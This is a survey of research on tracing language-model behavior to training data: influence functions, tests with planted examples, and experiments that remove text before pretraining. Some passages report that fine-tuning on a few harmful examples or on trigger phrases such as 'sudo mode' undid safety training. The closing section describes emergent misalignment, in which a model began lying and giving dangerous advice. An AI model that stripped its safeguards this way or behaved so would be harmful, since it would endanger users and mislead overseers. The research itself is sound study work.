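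In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and four formats of arithmetic. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, and the test problems reversed the order. When a model with 152 million parameters had just begun to solve the test problems, the researchers continued its training with one format removed. Without worked examples, it solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed random text instead. Removing verbal procedures or code made little difference, as the model still solved about 144 and 139 problems, respectively. This suggests that worked examples mattered more than descriptions of the method, but the worked examples also shared the test's format, so the experiment has the same ambiguity as the slope correlations.

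In the Cohere study, influence scores for the same prompts had an average correlation of only 0.02 between the 7B and 35B models. Ruis and colleagues connected this to the 2023 finding that larger models draw on more abstract texts. But in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, rankings of individual passages barely correlated between training runs that differed only in random seed, batch size or optimizer, so the Cohere scores might differ simply because the two models come from separate training runs. Patterns by format did carry over between runs, which suggests that conclusions about kinds of text are more reliable than conclusions about particular documents.

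Surface matching and a general procedure can also work together. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in part of the training data for Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When made to begin its answers to competition math problems with "Chicken", the retrained model got 37.2% right, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. An arbitrary word now triggered a general way of solving problems. Similarly, a model might write "I'm so sorry" because the user's message resembles others that received this reply, and the phrase might then trigger a much more general habit of helping people in trouble.

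### A proposed test on caring answers

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examines whether moral reasoning reflects "abstraction or replication" in OLMo-2-32B, another open model. The study retrieved documents with OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages with matching wording, so it would miss texts that share only a theme with the answer. For the model's English answers, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining, but pretraining supplies most of a model's data, so a high percentage is unsurprising.

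The correlation method could also be applied to caring answers. In this proposed design, whose numbers are invented, researchers would write 60 queries, with 20 on grief, 20 on medical fear and 20 in which a user asks for help to harm someone. Each would include a caring answer, which in the last group would be a refusal. The researchers would then compute the influence of several million documents on each answer and correlate the scores within and across the three situations. If the model matches surface features, correlations should be high only where the answers share wording or format. If it has learned separately how people talk about death, illness and violence, correlations should be high within each situation but low across them. If it has a general concept of welfare, some correlation should remain across all three.

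Shared tone could produce the same result. Suppose each influence score is the sum of unrelated contributions from the answer's tone, subject and concern for welfare. If tone is the only contribution that two answers share, and it accounts for 30% of the variation in each set of scores, their correlation will be 0.30. That is almost as high as the average for slope questions in the 7B model, and it requires no concept of welfare. Assistants' caring answers also tend to share a format, with a sentence of sympathy, a suggestion and an offer of help. "I'm sorry" can appear in both a condolence and a refusal, although it serves a different purpose in each.

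The controls therefore need to vary tone and concern independently. For example, a user might have found a lump and want to skip the scan:

| Answer | Correlation with warm answers about grief if tone explains it | If concern for welfare explains it |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry, waiting is frightening. Please keep the appointment." | High | High |
| "Keep the appointment. You need the scan." | Low | High |
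| "I'm so sorry, waiting is frightening. Please cancel the appointment." | High | Low or negative |
| "Cancel the appointment. You don't need the scan." | Low | Low or negative |

The second and third answers matter most. Suppose the first correlates at 0.25 with the answers about grief. If the third correlates at 0.22, nearly all of the apparent abstraction comes from tone or format. If the third drops to 0.05 while the second stays at 0.18, concern for the user becomes a much better explanation. Tracing the difference between matched answers, as Dai and colleagues did for grammar, would remove more of the shared wording.

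It would also help to include a warm answer to a trivial problem, such as a jammed printer, in the same layout as a condolence. Another useful control would be a refusal for a practical reason, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't open that file", which would show whether refusals to harm someone correlate with the other caring answers only because they share stock phrases. With 40 controls, the design would have 100 queries, the same number per model as in the Cohere study.

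The test should use a model whose pretraining and post-training data are both public, since either stage could produce the tone. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces how models express confidence to influential samples from both stages, so tracing a manner of speaking this way is feasible. The influence formula should also include the curvature from post-training.

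Even a clear correlation across situations could come from the model imitating a character who is considerate everywhere, and the method gives only an estimate. Retraining could at least establish whether the documents matter. *Rewriting History* (2025) edits pretraining documents and retrains OLMo models to measure the effect. Researchers could do the same with the documents that score highly in all three situations, rewriting them so that nobody's welfare is at stake while keeping the tone, then test the retrained model on a new situation, such as a dog in a hot car. If caring answers fell more than they did after similar edits to random documents, that would be good evidence that the model had learned something general from the high-scoring documents.

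## Finding planted examples in fine-tuned models

Nobody knows which pretraining texts led to a real assistant's caring answers, so researchers can't check whether a list of influential texts is correct. With fine-tuning, they can set up a test where the answer is known. They add a few examples of a distinctive behavior to an ordinary dataset, train a model on the mixture, and check whether an attribution method traces the behavior back to the added examples. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this kind, in which influence functions mostly failed.

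### Harmful examples among benign ones

Li and colleagues used chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which almost never complied with harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model on 20 examples of compliance, mixed with 20, 60 or 230 benign examples. Even in the largest mixture, the 20 examples undid the safety training. Llama-2's rate of compliance with new harmful requests rose from 0.24% to 90.48%, while fine-tuning on benign examples alone raised it only to 0.48%.

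The researchers then checked which training example each attribution method ranked first for a harmful answer. Three of the methods use gradients: the plain dot product, LiSSA, and DataInf, which approximates the inverse curvature with little compute. The fourth, representation similarity, ranks training examples by how similar the model's activations on them are to its activations on the query, here using the final layer at the last token. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was one of the 20 harmful ones.

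| Method | Llama-2, 20 harmful of 40 | Llama-2, 20 of 250 | Mistral, 20 of 40 | Mistral, 20 of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 95.0% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 96.0% |

Random guessing would be right 8% of the time in the larger mixture, so the dot product and LiSSA did far worse than chance on Llama-2. Noise alone would not cause this. A few benign examples with large gradients probably ranked first for almost every query. The harmful examples may also have had very small gradients, because fine-tuning ran for up to 50 passes over the data and the model may have memorized them. Dividing each gradient by its magnitude, as Chang and colleagues did when tracing facts, might have helped.

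Representation similarity looks less impressive below the top-ranked example. In the larger mixture, about ten of its top 20 examples were harmful when the model was Llama-2, but only about three were when it was Mistral. The gradient-based methods found two or three harmful examples in their top 20 for either model.

Li and colleagues also tested whether each method would match a query to training examples of the same class. For sentences expressing one of five emotions, the gradient-based methods were right 27% to 44% of the time, and representation similarity was right about 90% of the time. For ten ways of transforming a sentence, such as capitalizing every word, the gradient-based methods scored 14% to 54% and representation similarity scored 100%. All the methods did well on ten types of arithmetic problem.

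In the last test, the models learned to comply with harmful requests only when the request ended in a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode". With one trigger in the data, the gradient-based methods ranked an example with the right trigger first 72% to 82% of the time. With five triggers, their rate fell to between 16% and 43%, while representation similarity stayed above 95%.

### Whether the test is fair

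Li and colleagues count an example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the query. This is reasonable in the harmful-data test, at least for the 20 examples as a group, because the models stayed safe without them. It is harder to defend in the other tests. Training on an example with the trigger "do anything now" might also make a model comply after "sudo mode", but ranking that example as influential counts as a mistake. A keyword search for "sudo mode" would presumably get a perfect score without using the model.

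Scoring by category favors methods that measure resemblance. Suppose an assistant's post-training data include 500 condolences, but the assistant comforts bereaved users mainly because of a general lesson it learned from 5,000 replies to frightened patients. Representation similarity would probably still rank the condolences first, because it finds texts that the model represents similarly, whether or not they caused the behavior.

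As one check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the top-ranked training examples, pooled across all the queries. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by gradient-based methods. This is evidence against using gradient-based methods to choose training data. But a method that keeps picking the same few examples will produce a smaller and less varied training set, which could account for much of the difference.

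### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues name three causes, the first of which is error in approximating the inverse curvature. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. They argue that the curvature is then zero in most directions, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and correcting for curvature changes almost nothing.

Their derivation also needs the curvature to be small compared with the damping λ, which may not hold. Suppose 10 of 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest have zero. The average is 0.01, so the rule Grosse and colleagues used, which Li and colleagues say they followed, sets λ at 0.001. In the ten steep directions the correct inverse is about 1, but I/λ gives 1,000.

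LiSSA and the dot product probably have near-identical scores because Li and colleagues ran LiSSA for only ten steps. LiSSA starts from the plain gradient and corrects it step by step, which can take thousands of steps. DataInf's weakness is that it averages the inverses of the examples' curvatures instead of inverting their average. For two examples with curvatures of 0 and 2 and a damping of 0.1, the correct inverse is about 0.9, but DataInf gives 5.2.

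The second cause is that the models may not have converged. As fine-tuning went on, the gradient-based methods had low, unstable accuracy, while representation similarity stayed highly accurate. This fits older doubts about applying the formula to models that have not reached a minimum.

The third is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, though only the harmful data made it comply. But influence functions multiply the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length in different directions can have very different estimated effects.

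The study did not test EK-FAC, and it fine-tuned only attention layers, which Grosse and colleagues had left out. But a better approximation may not solve the problem. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom tested EK-FAC on a LoRA-tuned Gemma-2B and found that it predicted the effect of removing data no better than random guessing.

### Methods that follow the training steps

Giving a training example slightly more weight changes the parameters a little at the step that uses the example, and every later step then shrinks or preserves that change. Tracking the change exactly requires the model's state at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shortcut called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The main experiments used three segments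 and six saved checkpoints, and took roughly six times as much computation as ordinary influence functions.

Within one segment, SOURCE replaces the inverse curvature 1/σ in each direction with

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

where σ is the curvature, η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, a steep direction with σ = 10 gets a factor of 0.1, the same as 1/σ. A flat direction with σ = 0.01 gets 9.5 instead of 100, because 100 small steps could not have moved the parameters as far as the undamped formula assumes. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) gives a similar factor, 9.1. Damping can therefore stand in for the limited length of training, and ordinary influence functions are roughly SOURCE with a single segment.

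A later segment multiplies what the model learned earlier by e^(−ηKσ). With the same numbers, about 90% of a change remains in the flat direction and almost none where σ = 1. SOURCE can thus trace a model's behavior to an earlier training stage. This matters for caring answers because post-training may overwrite some of what the model learned in pretraining and leave the rest intact. In tests on image classifiers trained on two datasets in turn, SOURCE predicted the effect of removing data from the first dataset better than the alternatives did.

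Bae and colleagues judged methods by how well they predicted the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. SOURCE beat both EK-FAC influence functions and representation similarity on almost every task, though the largest model had only 120 million parameters. Every method's accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed only one example. They object that representation similarity is unconnected to what would happen if the data changed, and that it cannot identify examples that make an answer less likely. Its success at finding planted examples is therefore weak evidence that it predicts retraining well.

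When a random 1% of the training data was removed, the exact calculation in *MAGIC* produced predictions that had a rank correlation with the actual losses of 0.97 for Gemma-2B and 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. Accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

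Needing that much computation would rule out the 100 queries in the proposed test of caring answers, at least for a large model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the computation by measuring weighted combinations of queries. One backward pass through training gives the influence of every training example on one combination, and the method estimates each query's influences from a few such measurements. The paper's two algorithms outperformed other methods with the same compute budget on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

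However, the shortcut could distort a test for shared sources. If researchers measured only one combination, every query's estimated influences would be a multiple of the same list, and queries about grief and medical fear would appear to draw on identical texts. More measurements would weaken this effect, but the method could still produce some of the apparent overlap.

### How randomness limits any score

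No attribution method can predict from the data how repeated training runs on it will differ. Suppose the average effect of removing various subsets has variance V, and random variation between runs adds variance W. If researchers average R runs for each subset, even a perfect prediction of the average effects will have a correlation with the measured results of only

√( V / (V + W/R) )

When V and W are equal, the limit is 0.71 with one run per subset and 0.95 with ten. For a single example, V might be a hundredth of W, which would make the limit 0.10 with one run and 0.71 with a hundred. This may explain part of the sharp drop that Bae and colleagues saw for single examples.

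*MAGIC* avoids this limit by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the data weights change. Its high correlations therefore apply to one particular training run. This suits a developer who wants to know why an existing assistant gave a certain reply, but finding out whether stories about kind nurses reliably make assistants kinder would require averaging over many runs.

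An average over training runs can hide how much the runs differ. In a simple regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made predictions vary far more between runs. A set of training texts could similarly affect how reliably a model gives caring answers. Every run might give a caring answer 80% of the time with the texts, whereas without them eight runs in ten might always give one and the other two never. The average would be the same, but without the texts, a developer who trains only one model would have a 20% chance of getting one that never gives a caring answer.

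### Whether different methods agree

If methods that work in different ways ranked the same examples highly, that would be some reason to trust them all. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five datasets and seven LoRA-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's own activations or attention patterns, a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, or only shared words.

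Rankings by methods from different families agreed poorly, and the correlation between rankings based on gradients and those based on similarity of meaning was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on similarity of meaning.

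They suggest that agreement on pairs may explain why methods with poorly correlated rankings often do equally well in practice. But their test fits a separate rule for each query, and that rule can reverse the order, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite orders would pass perfectly. Those methods would lead to opposite conclusions about which texts made a caring answer more likely.

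Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbors of selected examples. Word matching often picked up repeated prompt templates, while gradients and activations more often grouped examples by structure or behavior. Some of those groups combined safety refusals with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff date. Their subjects differ, but in both the assistant says what it cannot do. The texts that influence a refusal to help someone cause harm could therefore be worded quite differently from the refusal and still have nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

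### Rewriting the influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influential examples are useful for changing a model even when removing them does little. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). They selected the top 2.5% of examples, which should encourage abstention, and the bottom 2.5%, which should discourage it. For each group, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote the responses, then retrained the model with the data in the same order.

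Deleting or doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
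| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect. Results for refusing harmful requests were similar. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the top-ranked responses to comply, OLMo2-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 84% to 42%. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 63%, and deleting the top-ranked examples left it at 83%.

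The ranking evidently picked out examples that mattered, since rewriting random examples in the same way had less effect. But it seems to have found relevant questions more reliably than responses that taught the relevant behavior. Both ends of the ranking contained many questions that were hard or impossible to answer, and new responses to such questions naturally affect abstention. It is much less clear what the original responses had contributed. If they mattered as the scores predicted, deleting them should have had a consistent effect, unless the model could learn the same thing from the other 97.5% of the data. Attempts to filter the wider post-training data of OLMo models had similar problems.

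The study also helps explain why resemblance and influence select different examples. Luo and colleagues selected other examples using a concept direction, in this case a direction in the model's activations that represented unanswerability. Rewriting those examples weakened abstention about as well but did little to strengthen it, probably because many of the responses already abstained. Resemblance finds examples that already show a behavior, which is what the planted-example tests measure. Influence can also find examples where a different response would have taught the model something new.

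Rewriting training examples is a powerful way to test where an assistant's caring answers come from, but the results are ambiguous. If developers rewrote influential condolences as brusque replies and the assistant became colder, the new replies might have taught it coldness even if the old ones had never taught it kindness. It would help separate the two effects if developers also tested deleting the condolences and replacing them with neutral text of the same length.

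The abstention results also suggest that the models learned something fairly narrow. The gains were largest for the two kinds of question used to compute influence, which were questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise. They were much smaller for subjective questions and for questions that lacked necessary context, even though a general concept of not knowing enough should help when context is missing. Rewriting random examples produced relatively broader gains. Luo and colleagues reasonably count this narrowness as an advantage, because they wanted a targeted change. It is discouraging for anyone hoping that a few hundred rewritten replies about grief would make an assistant kinder in general.

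## Removing a known kind of text before pretraining

Planted examples give researchers a known answer to check attribution methods against, but only in fine-tuning. For pretraining, researchers can remove every text of some kind from the corpus, train a second model from scratch on the rest, and compare its abilities with the original model's. If the second model lacks an ability that the original has, the original probably learned it from the removed texts, and a good attribution method should rank those texts highly as influences on that ability.

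Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran this test in *Under the Influence*, using four points of English grammar and several thousand facts. They trained GPT-2-type models with 125 million or 356 million parameters on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar test pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives accuracy for the largest training set.

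| Grammatical point | Correct sentence | Wrong sentence | All text | Relevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75% | 50% |
| Words that need a negation or a question | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98% | 91% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% |

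### How cleanly the removal worked

The result for reflexive pronouns is partly trivial. The researchers removed every sentence with a reflexive pronoun, so the second model had never seen the word "himself" and had little basis for preferring it to "herself". The filter for "there are" relied on automatic parsing and caught only 78% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample. The sentences it missed were probably enough for the model to learn the rule.

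Facts were even harder to remove. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers removed every sentence that named both places. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. Deleting every mention of a name as common as France or Europe would have changed the whole corpus. Even so, the accuracy of a model trained on Wikipedia, tested on 3,221 facts, fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

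This small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The original model got 659 of the facts right. The second model got 261 of these wrong, but got 158 right that the original had missed. Some of the gains came from having fewer plausible wrong answers. With Warsaw gone from the corpus, for instance, the model could choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers therefore judged attribution methods only on tests that the original model passed and the second model failed.

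### The contrast score

Like Dai and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues traced a preference between two matched sentences. They ranked training sentences by a contrast score:

contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the wrong sentence

For example, a news report about an injured boy might have an influence of 0.30 on "The boy hurt himself" and 0.29 on "The boy hurt herself", because it makes any sentence about a hurt boy more likely. Its contrast is only 0.01. The sentence "The king blamed himself" might have influences of 0.12 and 0.02, for a contrast of 0.10. It would rank below the news report by influence on the correct sentence, but well above it by contrast. (These numbers are invented.)

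For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", Sindlinger and colleagues found far fewer of the relevant sentences when they ranked by influence on the correct sentence alone than when they used the contrast. The two rankings were similar for the other two grammatical points and for facts.

The researchers tested three attribution methods on samples of 5 million sentences. One compares gradients without correcting for curvature. Another is TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for tracing facts. The third, K-FAC, is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, which made little difference here. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table shows how many of the ten highest-contrast sentences came from the removed text.

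| Grammatical point | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words that need a negation or a question | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below K-FAC |
| Word order after "which" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About the same as K-FAC |

For facts, the best method reached only 35% on the general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC here, and BM25 did worse than both.

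BM25 scores perfectly on reflexive pronouns because of how the test is designed. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so contrasting their keywords amounts to searching for "himself", and any sentence with a reflexive pronoun counts as a hit. The same contrast hurts BM25 on facts. When the correct sentence is "Paris is in France" and the wrong one is "Paris is in Germany", "Paris" cancels out and BM25 searches only for "France", but most sentences about France don't mention Paris.

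### What ranked highly without the property

Seven of the top ten sentences for reflexive pronouns contained no reflexive pronoun, but many of them could still have helped. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also teaches a model that a boy goes with masculine pronouns. For "anymore" and similar words, some highly ranked sentences had a negation but no such word. The researchers found such partial cues in most of the sentences that lacked the full property. "His" and "not" are common words, so the analysis would be more convincing if it also showed how often random sentences contained the same cues.

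The hits often shared the key word with the test sentence. When K-FAC found a sentence with a reflexive pronoun, it was the same pronoun as in the test sentence 96% of the time. For words like "anymore", the figure was 79%. Some of the overlap for reflexives is expected, because the test contrasts "himself" with "herself". But the overlap makes a high share of hits weak evidence that the model learned a general rule about reflexives.

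For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model named only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% named both. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues say these fragments rank highly because every gradient is scaled to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Chang and colleagues had introduced the same scaling because long, irrelevant texts were taking up too many of the top ranks, so it appears to replace one kind of noise with another.

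Two further checks give reasons for caution. For reflexive pronouns and word order, the methods found the removed text about as often on tests where its removal had mattered as on tests where it hadn't, so high scores may partly reflect resemblance rather than what the text taught the model. The researchers also compared different ways of computing K-FAC and EK-FAC scores, using 16 pairs of sentences per grammatical point. Rankings made with the compressed query gradients of the 2023 study had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other rankings, though the share of hits changed much less.

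### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues asked what helps a model learn a construction besides the sentences that contain it. Removing the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the construction lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, for all 15 constructions and from all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points.

They also tried removing the 60,000 sentences with the most keyword matches and, for the five constructions common enough, 60,000 sentences containing the construction itself. The table shows accuracy after each kind of removal.

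| Construction | Random sentences | Keyword matches | Sentences with the construction | Influential sentences without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural subjects | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| Agreement across a phrase like "of lights" | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Passives | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
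| "At least" and "at most" | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |

Removing keyword matches did no more harm than removing random sentences here, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain why the influential sentences mattered. More surprisingly, removing examples of the construction also did less harm than removing influential sentences without it. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers chose the influential sentences for their estimated effect, while they chose the examples at random and left between 13% and 87% of them in the corpus. Removing the most influential examples of each construction might have done just as much harm.

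Some of the "indirect" evidence is also more direct than the name suggests. One sentence that influenced the model's choice of "these books" over "this books" contained the phrase "those products". It counted as indirect only because "products" was not on the filter's list of nouns. Learning to say "these books" from "those products" is still generalization across words, but it is modest. A better example of generalization is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which influenced the choice of pronoun in sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from the pronoun.

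One of the largest losses was on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", where accuracy was 51% after random removal and 6% after removing the influential sentences. A model that knew nothing about the construction would be right about half the time. At 6%, the model consistently preferred the wrong sentence, so the removal must have changed a preference and not simply erased knowledge. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may come from the templates used to generate the test sentences.

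The paper's strongest evidence for a shared, more general ability comes from testing each retrained model on the other constructions. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another construction's evidence lowered it by a median of 0.3. When the evidence removed was for another construction, the average loss was 2.2 points if the two belonged to the same grammatical category and 0.4 points if they did not. Evidence for one kind of agreement therefore helped somewhat with other kinds, but most of its effect was specific to its own kind.

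These results differ from those of Sindlinger and colleagues, whose models fell to chance on reflexive pronouns. Different filters probably explain this. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every reflexive pronoun. For one of their reflexive constructions, Dai and colleagues removed only sentences with a relative clause inside the subject, about 0.01% of the corpus, so the model could still learn from other reflexives. Whether a model still learns an ability after filtering depends heavily on how broadly researchers define the text that teaches it.

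### Why keyword search does well on facts

Earlier fact-tracing experiments in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) show that keyword search can do better than model-based methods at finding training sentences that state a fact. The researchers fine-tuned a model on facts it had previously got wrong, so they knew which sentences had taught it each fact. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BM25, a keyword search method that doesn't use the model, scored 0.78. A method based on gradients scored 0.62 at best, representation similarity scored 0.64, and the two combined scored 0.68.

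The ranking reversed when they used invented facts about things with names like "entity-4". They wrote each name in four ways, including "IV-entity", and varied the wording of the facts. The gradient method now scored 1.00, representation similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.88. Only about half of BM25's top ten sentences stated the right fact, compared with nearly all of the gradient method's. Real facts had favored BM25 because the questions shared names with the sentences, and because the model may have partly known some of the facts, which leaves little gradient for attribution to detect.

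*FASTTRACK* (2024) also found that BM25's precision and recall dropped by a wide margin when the texts were reworded. A gradient-based method depended on surface form too, since it missed supporting facts when the training example arranged the question and answer differently. Akyürek and colleagues got their best results with representation similarity on real facts by using the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each word, so much of that method's success probably came from shared wording as well.

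Finding the sentence that states a fact also differs from finding the texts that make a model produce it. In the largest model Chang and colleagues tested, one training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's top choices.

Some of the passages TrackStar selected show how a text can support an answer without stating it. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a professor in California also named Alemayehu, and it had probably strengthened an association between the name and Ethiopia. A customer-service script could support a caring answer in the same indirect way.

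### How far influence agrees with shared wording

Keyword search takes much less compute than calculating influence, so researchers would like to know when they can use it instead. Anders and colleagues compared the two methods on whole answers to everyday prompts, such as one about a cat's favorite activity. In OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. Of the top 100 documents by keyword score, 34% were in the top 1,000 by influence, while only 28% of the top 100 by influence were in the top 1,000 by keyword score.

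A second test compared influence scores with keyword scores. For each prompt, the researchers mixed the top 100 documents by one score with 100 random documents, then used the other score to tell them apart. Influence scores ranked a top keyword match above a random document about 83% of the time. Keyword scores ranked a highly influential document above a random one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Texts that share a lot of wording with an answer therefore tend to be influential, but many influential texts have little wording in common with the answer.

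Anders and colleagues suggest using keyword search to find candidates and influence to rank them, which would take much less computation than scoring every text. For studying abstraction, that would bring back the problem that led Grosse and colleagues to give up their keyword filter. Agreement between the two rankings also varied widely by prompt, from almost identical to nothing in common, so the 11% average is a poor guide to any particular answer.

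### Why papers cite the 2023 study for opposite findings

Some papers cite Grosse and colleagues for the finding that influence follows surface wording, and others for the finding that it follows abstract themes. In its introduction and review of earlier work, *Under the Influence* cites the study for the finding that surface features drive the influence signal, but its discussion of limitations cites the same study for more abstract structures at larger scale. Dai and colleagues cite the study only for the finding about abstract themes, as a reason to expect different results from larger models.

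In the 2023 study, the surface description fits the model with 810 million parameters, and the abstract one fits the model with 52 billion, at least for parody, arithmetic and role-play. Neither is a general finding about influence functions. Even in the larger model, texts about simple facts shared the answer's wording.

Model size isn't the only factor. Dai and colleagues trained far smaller models than any in the 2023 study, yet sentence structure mattered more in them than vocabulary, partly because the researchers traced preferences instead of whole answers. Sindlinger and colleagues showed that this choice can change the ranking within a single model. Anyone citing the 2023 study for either description should therefore state the model's size and whether the researchers traced a whole answer or a preference.

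### Whether researchers could remove caring text

None of these experiments removed text about caring for people. Sindlinger and colleagues say their method can test a property only if a filter can separate texts that have it from texts that don't, and if the property comes from particular texts rather than from combinations of many texts. They chose grammar and facts because these seemed to meet both conditions, but the filters for facts and for "there are" still worked poorly.

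Concern for other people's welfare would be much harder to isolate. A search for "I'm so sorry" would miss a passage about an engineer who delays opening a bridge because of a cracked weld. A filter broad enough to catch that passage would remove a large share of fiction, news, medical writing and advice. A model trained on the remaining text might then give fewer caring answers only because it had learned less about people. And if 10 million documents in a corpus showed someone acting out of concern for another person, a filter that caught 78% of them, like the one for "there are", would leave 2.2 million, which could easily be enough to learn from.

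Removing one kind of caring text is more realistic. Following Dai and colleagues, researchers could take out every text about bereavement and check whether the model still replied kindly to the employee whose father had died. If it did, they could look for which remaining texts most influenced the reply. These might concern illness, frightened animals or delayed parcels. They could then remove those texts too and compare the effect with that of removing random texts of similar length and vocabulary.

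The most informative measurement would be how the removal affects other answers. If removing the influential texts also made the model more willing to tell a frightened patient to skip a scan, but left its arithmetic and its polite apologies for late deliveries unchanged, its kindness in situations of grief and illness would probably depend on a shared source. That result would be evidence against surface matching and against separately learned scripts for grief and illness, but not against imitation of a considerate character.

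The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to train 275 models, all far too small to be assistants. Another obstacle is that the removal may miss some texts. If a model still replies kindly to a bereaved user, that is evidence of generalization only if almost no texts about bereavement remain in its training data. Researchers would have to check this by hand, looking even for texts that never mention death, such as a letter that begins "I heard about your dad".

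## Narrow fine-tuning that spreads harmful behavior

Researchers have already run a version of the proposed bereavement experiment that takes less compute and tests harmful behavior instead of kindness. They fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of bad example, then asked it unrelated questions.

In the best-known result, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with a reply that contained insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the replies didn't warn about them. Afterward the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Emergent misalignment means broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

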